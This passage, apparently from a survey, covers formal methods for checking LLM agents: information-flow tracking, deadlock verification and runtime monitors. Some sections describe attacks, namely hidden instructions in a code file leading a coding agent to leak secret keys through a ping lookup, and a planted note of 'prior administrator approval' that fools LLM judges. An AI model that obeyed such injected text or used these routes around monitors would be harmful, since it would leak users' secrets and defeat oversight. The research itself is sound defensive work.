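The airline result is better evidence that blocking can help an agent finish its work. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model. In those 33, the success rate rose from 38.6% without FORGE to 69.7% with it. In the rest, it was 84.8% either way. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with FORGE. The Datalog policy also left out the airline's rule that agents make only one tool call at a time, and the agents broke that rule in about a third of the turns in which they called tools.

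Each check took well under a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once. Most of the extra time came from models responding to refusals. In the drug study, agents were refused 40 times, asked for the approval they had skipped, and tried again.

Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model translate the airline's rules into Datalog five times. They revised each translation until it agreed with a language-model judge on every recorded decision, then tested it in 15 new simulations. Two of the five succeeded in all 15, as the handwritten policy did, and the worst succeeded in ten. The main mistake was requiring an accepted reason for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The recorded decisions couldn't reveal this mistake because all three cancellations among them broke the rules, so even a policy that refused every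 cancellation would have agreed with the judge on those three.

### Why a cautious tracker blocks too much

Suppose the planning agent's message in the bank's graph is only about interest rates. FORGE still blocks it, because Dana's summary was in the model's context when the model wrote the message. The model might have written exactly the same message without the summary, in which case no information about Dana has flowed. But the trace doesn't show whether that is the case, and there is no reliable record of which inputs a model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research problem, since language models mix all their inputs.

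The label also persists. A single account summary cuts the planning agent off from the investment wing for as long as the summary stays in the agent's history. If the planning agent then writes to the research agent, the research agent's later messages inherit the label too.

Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o with two FORGE policies on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. The benchmark measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and, in separate runs, how often misleading text in tool results diverts it. One policy, modelled on the rules of Microsoft's FIDES, labels the whole context and blocks consequential calls once untrusted text has entered it. The other checks the individual arguments of each call.

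| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Runs diverted | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| Rules for individual arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

Both policies nearly eliminate diversions, but the first also blocks most of the useful work. The second recovers about half of that lost work by checking whether the user requested this kind of action and whether its destination came from the user or a trusted record. For example, if a user asks the agent to email Alice, it can still do so after reading a stranger's web page.

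This doesn't help the bank much, because it shows who chose the recipient, and the bank needs to know what the message reveals. If an employee asks the planning agent to brief the investment wing, a trusted person has chosen the recipient, but Dana's balance still shouldn't be in the briefing.

A policy can also examine the text itself. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants. A manager's agent asked when an employee was free, and the employee's agent drafted a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. A Datalog rule used a language model to check whether the draft gave reasons he was busy, and blocked it. The second draft gave only the times. Noninterference would forbid even that reply, because the times come from a private calendar, so this policy is closer to what people want. But it relies on a language model's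 judgment, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that cleverly worded text could get past the check.

### Keeping data out of the planner's context

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids much of the mixing by separating planning from reading. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the tools' results. It writes a program, and ordinary software runs it. If a step involves interpreting text, such as summarizing a document, a second model does it without access to any tools. The software tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. For the bank, the program might be:

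```
rates = get_rates()
record = read_account("Dana")
summary = summarize(record)
send("investment", rates)
send("investment", summary)
```

The software can allow the first message and refuse the second, because only *summary* derives from *record*. A tracker that labelled the whole conversation would refuse both.

This design makes the agent less flexible, because results can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add steps that the planner didn't foresee. A request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" is hard to turn into a program before anyone has read the list. The labels also disappear if one CaMeL agent pastes a value into the instructions it sends to another, since the second agent treats its instructions as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore send instructions and data between agents separately, and keep the labels attached to the data.

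FIDES, described by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner decide as it goes. Every value has labels for how far to trust it and who may read it. When the system combines two values, the result carries the restrictions of both. For example, if consumer staff and auditors may read an account, and auditors and investment staff may read a forecast, then only auditors may read a text derived from both.

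If a tool result would make the label on the planner's context stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also open the variable, which puts the stricter label on everything it does afterwards. As a compromise, it can have a separate model answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes or no is too short to carry instructions, so a policy can accept it even when the email is untrusted. But a yes or no can still reveal confidential data, such as whether Dana has missed a mortgage payment.

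Costa and colleagues measured how hiding values affects task completion on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, averaged over the four groups of tasks, an ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policy checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 61% without checks and 50% with them. Hiding values therefore lowered the completion rate without checks but raised it with them. The loss without checks shrank to 6.3 percentage points with o1, a better model. The 33.2% in FORGE's comparison therefore seems unfair to FIDES as a design, because that test used FIDES's rules with an ordinary agent that couldn't hide anything.

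This evidence has a gap for the bank, since FIDES hid values in the tests only because they were untrusted, never because they were confidential.

Published accounts differ on how much CaMeL affects task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

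Kolluri and colleagues, who work mostly at Microsoft, argue that this comparison is lopsided because it sets an agent that gets no human help against one that may do anything, whereas real products ask a person before consequential actions. They measured the share of tasks that agents running o3-mini could finish without needing any approval. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, and finished 59.1%.

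Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving every action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out one-time approval for secrets, because whether private information can be released depends on the situation. A person has to approve each call instead. At the bank, a compliance officer would have to read each message that mixed Dana's account with anything meant for the investment wing.

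### Finding the routes in advance

FORGE, CaMeL and FIDES make decisions while agents are running. Amazon also analyzes data flows beforehand. Cook told All Things Distributed that the AWS security team analyzes whole services to maintain rules such as "credentials are never logged". He told Software Engineering Daily that the analysis examines a service's code and infrastructure to find where data could go, without following the data itself. He suggested that companies could do the same for agents connected to their databases, for instance to ensure that one customer's personal details never contribute to another customer's answer.

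An analysis of this kind considers all possible runs, so it can find a potential leak before one happens. It can't trace what happens inside a language model, so the safe assumption is that anything that goes into a model may come out. In the bank, the analysis would report the route from the accounts through the service and planning agents to the investment wing, even if no agent had ever used that route. The bank could then close it by giving each wing its own planning agent, with no context shared between the two.

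## TraceFix and message charts: checking how several agents coordinate

A group of agents can also fail when no information leaks and each individual action is allowed. Suppose the shop splits returns between two agents. The refund agent asks the warehouse agent to inspect a returned item, waits for the message "accept", and then pays. The warehouse agent either sends "accept" or asks for the order number and waits for a reply. If it asks, both agents wait forever, because the refund agent is waiting only for "accept" and never reads the question.

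This is a deadlock, a state in which no agent can take another step but the work is unfinished. A gateway can't prevent it, because asking a question and waiting for a reply are both permitted, and once the agents are stuck, they make no more calls for the gateway to refuse. Testing may also miss it, because the exchange works whenever the warehouse agent recognizes the parcel.

### How often agents get stuck

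Deadlocks also arise when agents compete for shared resources. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measures this with a classic puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, no forks are left and nobody can eat.

In the main test, five copies of a language model played the philosophers for up to 30 turns. On each turn, a copy could grab a fork, put its forks down or wait. The table shows the share of games that ended in deadlock. Each figure is based on 20 or 30 games.

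| Model | Everybody acts at once | One acts at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, all five models did worse than choosing at random, although GPT-5.2's gap could be due to chance. Identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same move, which causes the problem.

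These figures include more than true deadlocks. A game counts as soon as every fork is taken and nobody holds two, even though a philosopher could still put one down. Games that run out of time also count, which explains Claude's odd result when the philosophers took turns, since Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting.

Adding one paragraph to the prompt cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to zero in 20 games. The paragraph told even-numbered philosophers to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to reach for the left. Five philosophers can hold one fork each only if they all hold the left one or all hold the right one, and the new rule prevents both. Three rounds of discussion before each move also brought the rate to zero, but a single round left it at 86.7%.

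Hasan and BusiReddyGari overstate their results when they conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Under the same default protocol, the rates ranged from 25% to 90% across models, and they tried the new prompts and the extra discussion only on Gemini. Twenty games without a deadlock are also compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. Ruling out deadlock requires a proof about the protocol and some assurance that the agents follow it.

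### Model checking, one state at a time

A model checker explores every situation a system can reach. It needs a list of possible states and the steps that lead from one to another. For a language-model agent, Dantas and colleagues describe a state as the agent's configuration, such as its progress on the task, its memory and its earlier tool calls. For the shop's two agents, it is enough to record where each one is in its instructions and which messages are unread:

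| State | Refund agent | Warehouse agent | Unread message | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About to request an inspection | Waiting for a request | None | 2 |
| 2 | Waiting for "accept" | Waiting for a request | "inspect" | 3 |
| 3 | Waiting for "accept" | Deciding | None | 4 or 5 |
| 4 | Waiting for "accept" | Finished | "accept" | 6 |
| 5 | Waiting for "accept" | Waiting for an order number | "which order?" | None |
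| 6 | Finished, refund paid | Finished | None | None |

The checker starts at state 1 and lists every state that could come next, then does the same for each new state until it finds no more. A language model decides what happens in state 3, so the checker follows both branches, even if one is unlikely. States 5 and 6 have no next state. State 6 is fine because both agents have finished, but in state 5 both are still waiting, so the checker reports a deadlock and gives the path 1, 2, 3, 5 as its counterexample.

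The path shows that the refund agent should also listen for the question, answer it and go back to waiting. With this change, state 5 leads to state 7, in which the refund agent is about to reply, and then to state 8, in which the order number is unread. From there the system returns to state 3, and the warehouse agent decides again. The checker now finds eight states, and only the one in which both agents have finished has no next state.

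### TraceFix: repairing a protocol with counterexamples

Eight states are easy to check by hand, but the number of states grows very quickly with more agents and messages. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates both the search and the repairs.

TraceFix gives a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, an English description of a task. The model first lists the agents, the resources they share, the channels between them, and the messages each channel may carry. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that looks like ordinary program code. Software translates the PlusCal into TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once, and the TLC model checker explores the possible states. Where an agent must choose, the PlusCal contains an "either/or", and TLC follows every branch. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample,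 revises the steps and submits them again.

TLC checks that the agents can't deadlock and that two agents never hold the same lock (an exclusive claim on a resource) at the same time. It also checks that no lock is still held and no message is unread when all the agents have finished. A protocol in which every agent stopped immediately would pass, because none of these checks requires the agents to do any work.

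To keep the search finite, TraceFix allows at most three unread messages per channel by default and reports any run that exceeds the limit as a violation. Xia and colleagues repeated the check on five of the hardest tasks with limits of five and seven. They found no new violations, though one task ran out of time at every limit.

The benchmark has 48 tasks with three to seven agents each, in settings such as software development and drug discovery. Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The protocols that passed on the first attempt included 14 of the 16 for easy tasks but only four of the 16 for hard ones. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and TLC checked each final protocol in under a minute.

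All nine tasks that involved only locks passed immediately. The model used the standard solution, in which every agent takes the locks in the same fixed order. Messages caused far more trouble, especially when an agent could send work back for revision. In one task, seven agents produce a survey paper, and the data analyst was supposed to stop after serving each researcher once. TLC found a 97-step sequence in which the reviewer asks a researcher for changes and the researcher requests new figures from the analyst, who has already finished. The researcher, the reviewer and the editor then wait forever. In the repaired version, the analyst tracks which researchers are done instead of counting requests.

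Of the 29 repairs, 20 fixed deadlocks. Another five were needed because TLC ran out of time, so the model lowered the message limit or simplified how the protocol described retries. The live agents could still retry in the original way. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then covers the simplified protocol, which may leave out behaviour the task needs. This weakens the claim that all 48 protocols passed.

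### What happens when the agents run

TraceFix puts each agent's verified steps into its prompt. A monitor rejects any message or lock request that the protocol doesn't declare, but it doesn't check the order of steps, so an agent can still skip one.

Xia and colleagues compared this design with three others on simulated versions of the tasks, deliberately making tools fail in some runs. The table shows results for GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs per design. "Stuck" includes livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress.

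| Design | Objectives met, on average | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol in the prompt, with a monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, no monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator that handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Group chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator's agents got stuck least often but finished far fewer tasks, because they couldn't adapt when a tool failed. Guards on single agents showed the same trade-off.

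With the weaker GPT-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the designs with a monitor or mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol for the smaller drop. But the agents without a monitor also had the protocol in their prompts, so enforcement is a likelier explanation.

A separate experiment isolates the effect of verification. For each of 15 tasks, Xia and colleagues ran one protocol that had failed TLC's check and one that had passed, both with the same monitor. Agents got stuck in 31.1% of runs with the failed protocols and 14.1% with the verified ones, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. This is good evidence that the repairs help. But the live system still falls well short of the proof, which rules out deadlock when agents follow the protocol. Xia and colleagues blame the remaining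 deadlocks under the monitor on agents that departed from the order of steps. Some of the stuck runs may also be livelocks, which TLC never checked for.

In one flawed protocol, a developer agent could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a testing agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. This deadlock didn't occur in any of the nine live runs, so live testing alone might never have revealed it, although the agents missed more objectives when tools failed.

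### Message charts: writing the whole exchange once

A different approach is to write protocols in a language that can't express a deadlock. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), a person or a language model describes the whole exchange in a single workflow, and software derives each agent's part from it. The workflow language is a written form of message sequence charts, which are diagrams with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. The language adds decisions and loops, each controlled by one named agent.

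In a slightly simplified version of this language, the shop's repaired protocol looks like this:

```
msg Refund(order) -> Warehouse(order)
act Warehouse: unclear = inspect(order)
while unclear @ Warehouse do
    msg Warehouse(question) -> Refund(question)
    act Refund: answer = look_up(question)
    msg Refund(answer) -> Warehouse(answer)
    act Warehouse: unclear = inspect(answer)
exit
    msg Warehouse(accept) -> Refund(accept)
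    act Refund: receipt = pay(order)
```

Here "msg" sends a message, "act" is something one agent does alone, and "@ Warehouse" means that the warehouse agent decides whether the loop continues. Deriving one agent's part is called projection. The refund agent's projection is:

```
send order to Warehouse
while Warehouse signals "continue" do
    receive question from Warehouse
    answer = look_up(question)
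    send answer to Warehouse
exit when Warehouse signals "stop"
    receive accept from Warehouse
    receipt = pay(order)
```

The rules are mechanical. Each message becomes a "send" in the sender's program and a "receive" in the receiver's. Each action goes into the program of the agent that performs it, and each decision into the program of the agent in charge of it. The deciding agent must also signal the outcome to every other agent involved in what follows, so the warehouse agent's program sends "continue" before each question and "stop" before "accept".

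These signals prevent the original deadlock because the refund agent can always determine which message to expect. Bollig and colleagues show that such signals are sometimes necessary. If one agent tosses a coin until it gets tails, and another must take one step per round, the second agent can't determine when to stop without a signal.

Bollig and colleagues prove that every projected program is free of deadlock, meaning that any partly completed run can be extended to a complete one. The proof, which they checked in Lean, covers workflows of any size and any number of unread messages, so it needs neither a search through states nor TraceFix's message limits.

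Their Python implementation, ZipperGen, uses ordinary software to run each agent's program and calls the language model only for individual actions, such as inspecting an item. The model therefore can't skip a step, whereas TraceFix's agents can. However, ZipperGen's language has no locks. Agents can still get stuck if two actions call tools that wait for each other's files, because the proof treats each action as a single step that always finishes.

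Bollig and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the structure of the messages. It does not cover whether a model's output or a tool's result is correct, or whether the task succeeds. If the warehouse agent accepts a box of bricks as a return, the refund goes out without breaking any rule of the protocol.

In a small experiment, language models had to write workflows that split an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. If the problem involved division by zero, the whole answer was supposed to be 0. All ten of GPT-4.1's first attempts were valid workflows and ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four replaced only the division with 0 and got −10.

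### Finishing with outdated information

Agents can also finish on time and still go wrong because one changed something another was relying on. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of a travel agent that reads a trip's date, 14 June, and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June.

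Khan calls this "stale generation". It occurs when agent A reads a value, agent B changes it, and A then commits work based on the old value:

A's read time < B's write time < A's write time, and the value A read ≠ the value B wrote

Databases have long had similar problems, but a language model makes the gap between reading and writing much longer. Khan describes three other anomalies in TLA+ as well:

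| Anomaly | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call |
| Causal cascade | An agent's work stands although the system has undone earlier work it relied on |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended |

TLC produced an example of each with at most two agents. Khan also reproduced a related, already documented bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. The bug causes one update to silently overwrite another.

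One way to prevent stale generation is to lock the trip record while the agent is writing. In Khan's tests, locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking also reintroduces the risk of deadlock. The alternative is to let agents work freely, check before each commit whether anything they read has changed, and redo the work if it has. This used about 8% more tokens on one workload and added no clear overhead on the others.

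It is hard to tell how often such protection is needed. Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but Khan designed the 1% workload to produce a very low rate and the 100% workload to produce a very high one. An outdated value also doesn't always affect the agent's decision. Depending on the agent's role, seeing the new value changed its decision in 0% to 100% of the flagged cases.

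### Thirty properties for agents that delegate

TraceFix and ZipperGen each need a protocol for a particular task. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) instead lists properties that any system of delegating agents should have.

They use two models. In the first, a "host agent" receives a user's request, splits it into subtasks, assigns these to other agents or tools, and combines the results. The other model follows a single subtask through states such as "created", "awaiting dependency", "in progress", "failed" and "completed". Allegrini and colleagues write 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the subtask. The main classes are:

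- **Liveness:** every request eventually gets a response.
- **Safety:** the system never uses an outside agent that hasn't passed validation.
- **Completeness:** every request leads either to a plan or to an attempt to clarify what the user wants.
- **Fairness:** every call to an outside agent or tool eventually gets a response.

The formulas use a form of temporal logic that can distinguish between all possible futures and at least one. In it, AG means "always, on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". A liveness property and a safety property look like this:

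AG (request → AF response)

AG (subtask starts → every subtask it depends on is completed)

A third operator, EF, means "eventually, on at least one path". Allegrini and colleagues write "EF response" for the property that it is always possible to reach a state in which the host replies. That formula is too weak, because it requires only that some path from the start leads to a reply, so a system that could get permanently stuck on other paths would satisfy it. The correct formula for the property they describe in English is "AG EF response".

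Allegrini and colleagues don't report checking any of the properties on a running system. In their case study, they argue that certain properties would counter certain attacks, and they assume that a working module for validating outside agents already exists. Running a model checker on the two models might have exposed some problems. One property requires the host to eventually clarify every user's intent, which it can't do if the user stops replying. Another requires every subtask the host dispatches to eventually start, which fails if the user can cancel it first.

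The fairness properties have a similar weakness. No host can guarantee that another company's server will respond, so these properties are assumptions about the outside world unless the host treats a timeout as a response.

### Treating the model's output as an arbitrary choice

Many of these properties depend on what a language model does, which nobody can predict reliably. *AgentVerify* (2026) therefore treats the model as a "non-deterministic oracle", which may return any of its possible outputs at any time. Everything around the model is ordinary software with a finite number of states. TraceFix's "either/or" and the branch at state 3 in the shop's protocol treat the model's output the same way.

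This makes a safety proof independent of the model's behaviour. Whatever the warehouse agent's model does, it follows one of the paths the checker has already explored. If none of those paths contains a deadlock, the real system can't deadlock. As with a rule enforced at a gateway, the proof still holds if the shop switches to another model.

The proof applies only if the checker explores every path the agents can take. If the warehouse agent could also reply "try again tomorrow", but the checker's model had no such branch, the proof wouldn't apply. TraceFix's live agents violated this condition when they took steps out of order.

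The same assumption weakens claims of eventual success. In the repaired protocol, the system can go from state 3 through states 5, 7 and 8 and back to state 3 forever, with the warehouse agent asking the same question each time. A real model would probably recognize the order after one or two answers, but the checker treats the model's choices as arbitrary, so it must allow for a model that never does. "The customer eventually gets a refund" is therefore false in the checker's model, even if it is nearly always true in practice. The checker can prove at most that a refund remains possible from every state, which is also what Bollig and colleagues mean by deadlock freedom. Their proof covers only runs that end, so it assumes that every loop eventually stops.

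TraceFix doesn't check liveness. Xia and colleagues point out that a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting a draft, so requiring every run to end would rule out correct protocols.

One remedy is to assume that if the model faces the same choice again and again, it will eventually pick each option. But this is an assumption about the model's behaviour, which the safety proof did not need.

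Limiting the number of rounds works better. If the warehouse agent may ask at most three questions before a member of staff takes over, the loop ends whatever the model says, as long as each call to the model returns. Bollig and colleagues do this in an example where two models discuss a medical diagnosis. If the models still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, the system returns "unknown", so the user always gets a response.

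*AgentVerify* includes 23 rule templates, some for liveness properties, such as a requirement that every request to a tool server eventually gets a response. Its experiments check recorded traces from 15 artificial scenarios, so they cover only the choices the model happened to make, not the others it could have made. The temporal rules achieved 86.7% accuracy, compared with 80% for simple checks on individual actions, a difference of one scenario. The version that monitored agents while they ran scored only 6.7%, mostly because the violations unfolded over more steps than it could track.

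Other researchers replace the arbitrary choice with information about how a particular model behaves. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which estimates the probability of each step from recorded runs and then calculates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. With these estimates, the shop could work out roughly how often a customer would still be waiting after three questions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and queries the model itself for its decision in each state. The model must always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers fix its random seeds. Both methods give results that apply only to the model examined, so the shop would have to repeat the work after every update.

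## What the cases share and which properties can be checked

In nearly all of these systems, a language model writes an answer, a tool call, a plan or a protocol, and ordinary software checks it against explicit rules. Xia and colleagues explain that this is appealing for coordination protocols because a correct one is hard to write but can be checked mechanically. The other checks have the same appeal, but what each one proves depends on what it examines, which varies between systems.

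| Property | Example | Logic | When the check runs | What it proves | What it takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to a resource (Zelkova) | Strangers can't read a company's files | Formulas over text, numbers and IP addresses, for SMT solvers | When someone changes the policy | No request the policy allows goes beyond a stated limit | The definition of the limit, such as "public" |
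| An answer's agreement with a policy (Automated Reasoning checks) | "You can't get a refund after 45 days" | If-then rules with arithmetic, for an SMT solver | After the chatbot writes the answer | The translated answer follows from the translated policy and facts | Both translations, and the facts |
| A single tool call (Policy in AgentCore) | Refunds stay below $500 | Cedar | Just before the call, plus an analysis when someone changes the rules | No call gets through without a matching permit or against a forbid | The call's arguments, and the absence of routes around the gateway |
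| A sequence of actions (Soteria) | An identity check comes before any booking change | Rules about traces, for Dafny and Z3 | On the plan, then before each call | Every path through the plan obeys the rules | The descriptions of what the tools do |
| A data flow (FORGE) | Account data stays out of the investment wing | Datalog rules on a graph of events | Just before each action | No recorded chain of dependencies links the data to a message that goes out | The completeness of the graph, and the labels on the data |
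| Coordination (TraceFix) | Agents never wait for each other forever | TLA+, for a model checker | Before the agents start | The protocol can't reach a stuck state, within a limit on unread messages | The agents' adherence to the protocol |

A refund limit concerns a single call, a rule about order concerns a whole run, and noninterference and freedom from deadlock concern every possible run of the system. These differences determine whether a monitor is enough or someone has to analyze the system in advance.

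### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work this way, and so do the gateways that check tool calls. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The proof rests on three limits:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself.
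2. The monitor can't see the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop it, even if later steps would have put things right, because the run might end there.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A rule that fits all three limits is a safety property.

"Never refund twice" is a safety rule that a monitor can enforce by keeping a list of refunded orders. The monitor adds order 1182 when the first refund goes out and refuses the next refund for 1182. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that uses an SMT solver to make such decisions. It explains that a safety rule about a recorded trace becomes a finite formula because the trace is finite. For a trace of three refunds, the formula for "never refund twice" compares the order numbers of the first and second refunds, the first and third, and the second and third.

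A monitor can't enforce "every request is eventually answered" because it never reaches a step at which the rule has failed. If it stops the agent, the customer gets no answer. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can obey by doing nothing.

Adding a deadline is of limited help. "The customer gets an answer within ten minutes" is a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce a rule like this because it can stop the program but can't stop time from passing. It can enforce "the customer gets an answer within ten tool calls" by refusing the eleventh call, which keeps the agent from breaking the rule but leaves the customer without an answer.

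Deadlock poses a similar problem. "The agents never get stuck" is a safety property if a stuck state can be recognized. But a monitor that halts the agents just before they get stuck doesn't help, because halted agents make no progress either, so someone has to fix the protocol before the agents run.

Noninterference does not meet the first limit because it is defined by comparing runs. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule. This is why FORGE also blocks some harmless messages.

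Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's result to agents whose actions are irreversible. For example, a monitor could enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation if it could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived. A gateway that must allow or refuse each payment immediately can't enforce the rule, because it can't undo a payment it has allowed, and refusing one would also block runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

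Having a plan makes it possible to check more properties. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds temporal logic to CaMeL, gives the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. *CaMeLoT* treats this as a liveness property and checks it on the plan, which also avoids running a plan that was bound to fail. A gateway could enforce part of the rule if finishing required a tool call, since it could refuse that call while the ticket was open, but the agent might then never finish.

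Enforcing a rule can be much easier than analyzing it. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go both up and down, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. An algorithm can always determine this if the counters only go up and each is compared only with a fixed number, as in a cap on each customer's total refunds. This is encouraging for languages like Dogwood, whose rules about the past Cedar's current tools cannot analyze.

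### Rules that hold with a stated probability

The logics in the table give yes-or-no results, but a company may be satisfied with a rule that nearly always holds. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express such rules. In PCTL, P≥0.99 [rule] means "the rule holds with probability at least 0.99". Dantas and colleagues suggest requiring that the probability of an agent accessing data without first authenticating be below 0.01.

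Checking such a rule requires a probability for every step. In the shop's repaired protocol, the warehouse agent either accepts a parcel or asks another question. Suppose it asks with probability 0.2 each time. The probability that it eventually accepts is:

0.8 + (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.2² × 0.8) + … = 1

The customer therefore gets the refund with probability 1. An ordinary model checker can't prove that the refund eventually arrives, because the agent could keep asking questions forever, but PCTL assigns that endless loop probability 0. PCTL can also express more useful limits, such as "P<0.01 [the agent asks a third question]", which holds because the probability of a third question is 0.2³ = 0.008.

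These results depend on the probability of asking a question staying at 0.2. If the parcel's label is unreadable, an agent that has asked once will probably ask again. If the probability rises to 0.9 after the first question, the probability of a third question is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, about twenty times as high. The calculation used a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state, but a language model's next step can depend on the whole conversation. Adding states for "asked once" and "asked twice" would help, though each new state needs its own data.

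It takes many test runs to show that violations are rare. Even if the runs are independent and resemble real use, it takes about 300 without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to conclude that it is below 0.01%.

ProbGuard, which learns its probabilities from recorded runs, shows that rough estimates can be useful. According to Dantas and colleagues, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation in driving tests, without false alarms. It also reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% among household agents, which still completed about 80% of their tasks. Its statistical bounds relate the accuracy of its warnings to the number of recorded runs, but future runs may differ from the recorded ones because a company switches models, or because an attacker finds a prompt that works and uses it every time.

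The monitor can change the probabilities too. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until a monitor blocks something, after which one stops safely and the other tries a new violation. Logs from unmonitored runs can't distinguish them, however many there are. Ray also ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a language model to judge each call. A strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only with the gate. A more lenient gate stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 succeeded only with it. Random variation between runs may account for some of these reversals.

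A company could instead limit a rate it observes directly, such as the share of false alarms over the past week. That requires no prediction. But *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that plain temporal logic can't calculate rates, so such a rule needs a language with arithmetic.

### Four assumptions behind the guarantees

Every guarantee in the table depends on some mixture of four assumptions.

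One is that the formal rule matches what people meant. The chatbot check depends on this most, because language models translate both the policy and every answer. Schneider recommended deriving consequences from a formal rule and checking whether any contradict the informal requirement, much as Amazon's reviewers now do with generated test cases. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that checks a policy against its purpose. The user states what the policy should guarantee, for instance that secret data never enters the agent's context, and a language model looks for a Lean proof that no sequence of allowed actions can violate that guarantee. *Tether* reports seven such guarantees for its test policy. This check can expose a policy that fails its stated purpose, but somebody still has to state the right purpose.

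The second assumption is that all relevant actions pass through the check. Data-flow tracking depends on this most. A gateway that limits refunds only has to intercept refunds, but FORGE has to monitor the original data and every message that might carry it. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if somebody has identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones.

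*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a gap in the approval rules of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The rules required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the computer's name to find its address. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in that name, so the lookup would send the keys to the attacker.

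The third assumption, that the inputs to the check are true, matters most for single tool calls, because the language model writes their arguments. Inputs that another language model supplies are also easy to corrupt. Ray added a short note to the text that language-model judges saw, claiming that an administrator had given prior approval. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges.

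The fourth assumption is that tools behave as described. Soteria's plans depend on it most, because the verifier relies on each tool's contract. Run-time rules also depend on it. If a payment tool times out, retries by itself and refunds the customer twice, a monitor that enforces "never refund twice" will miss the second refund because it detects only one call.

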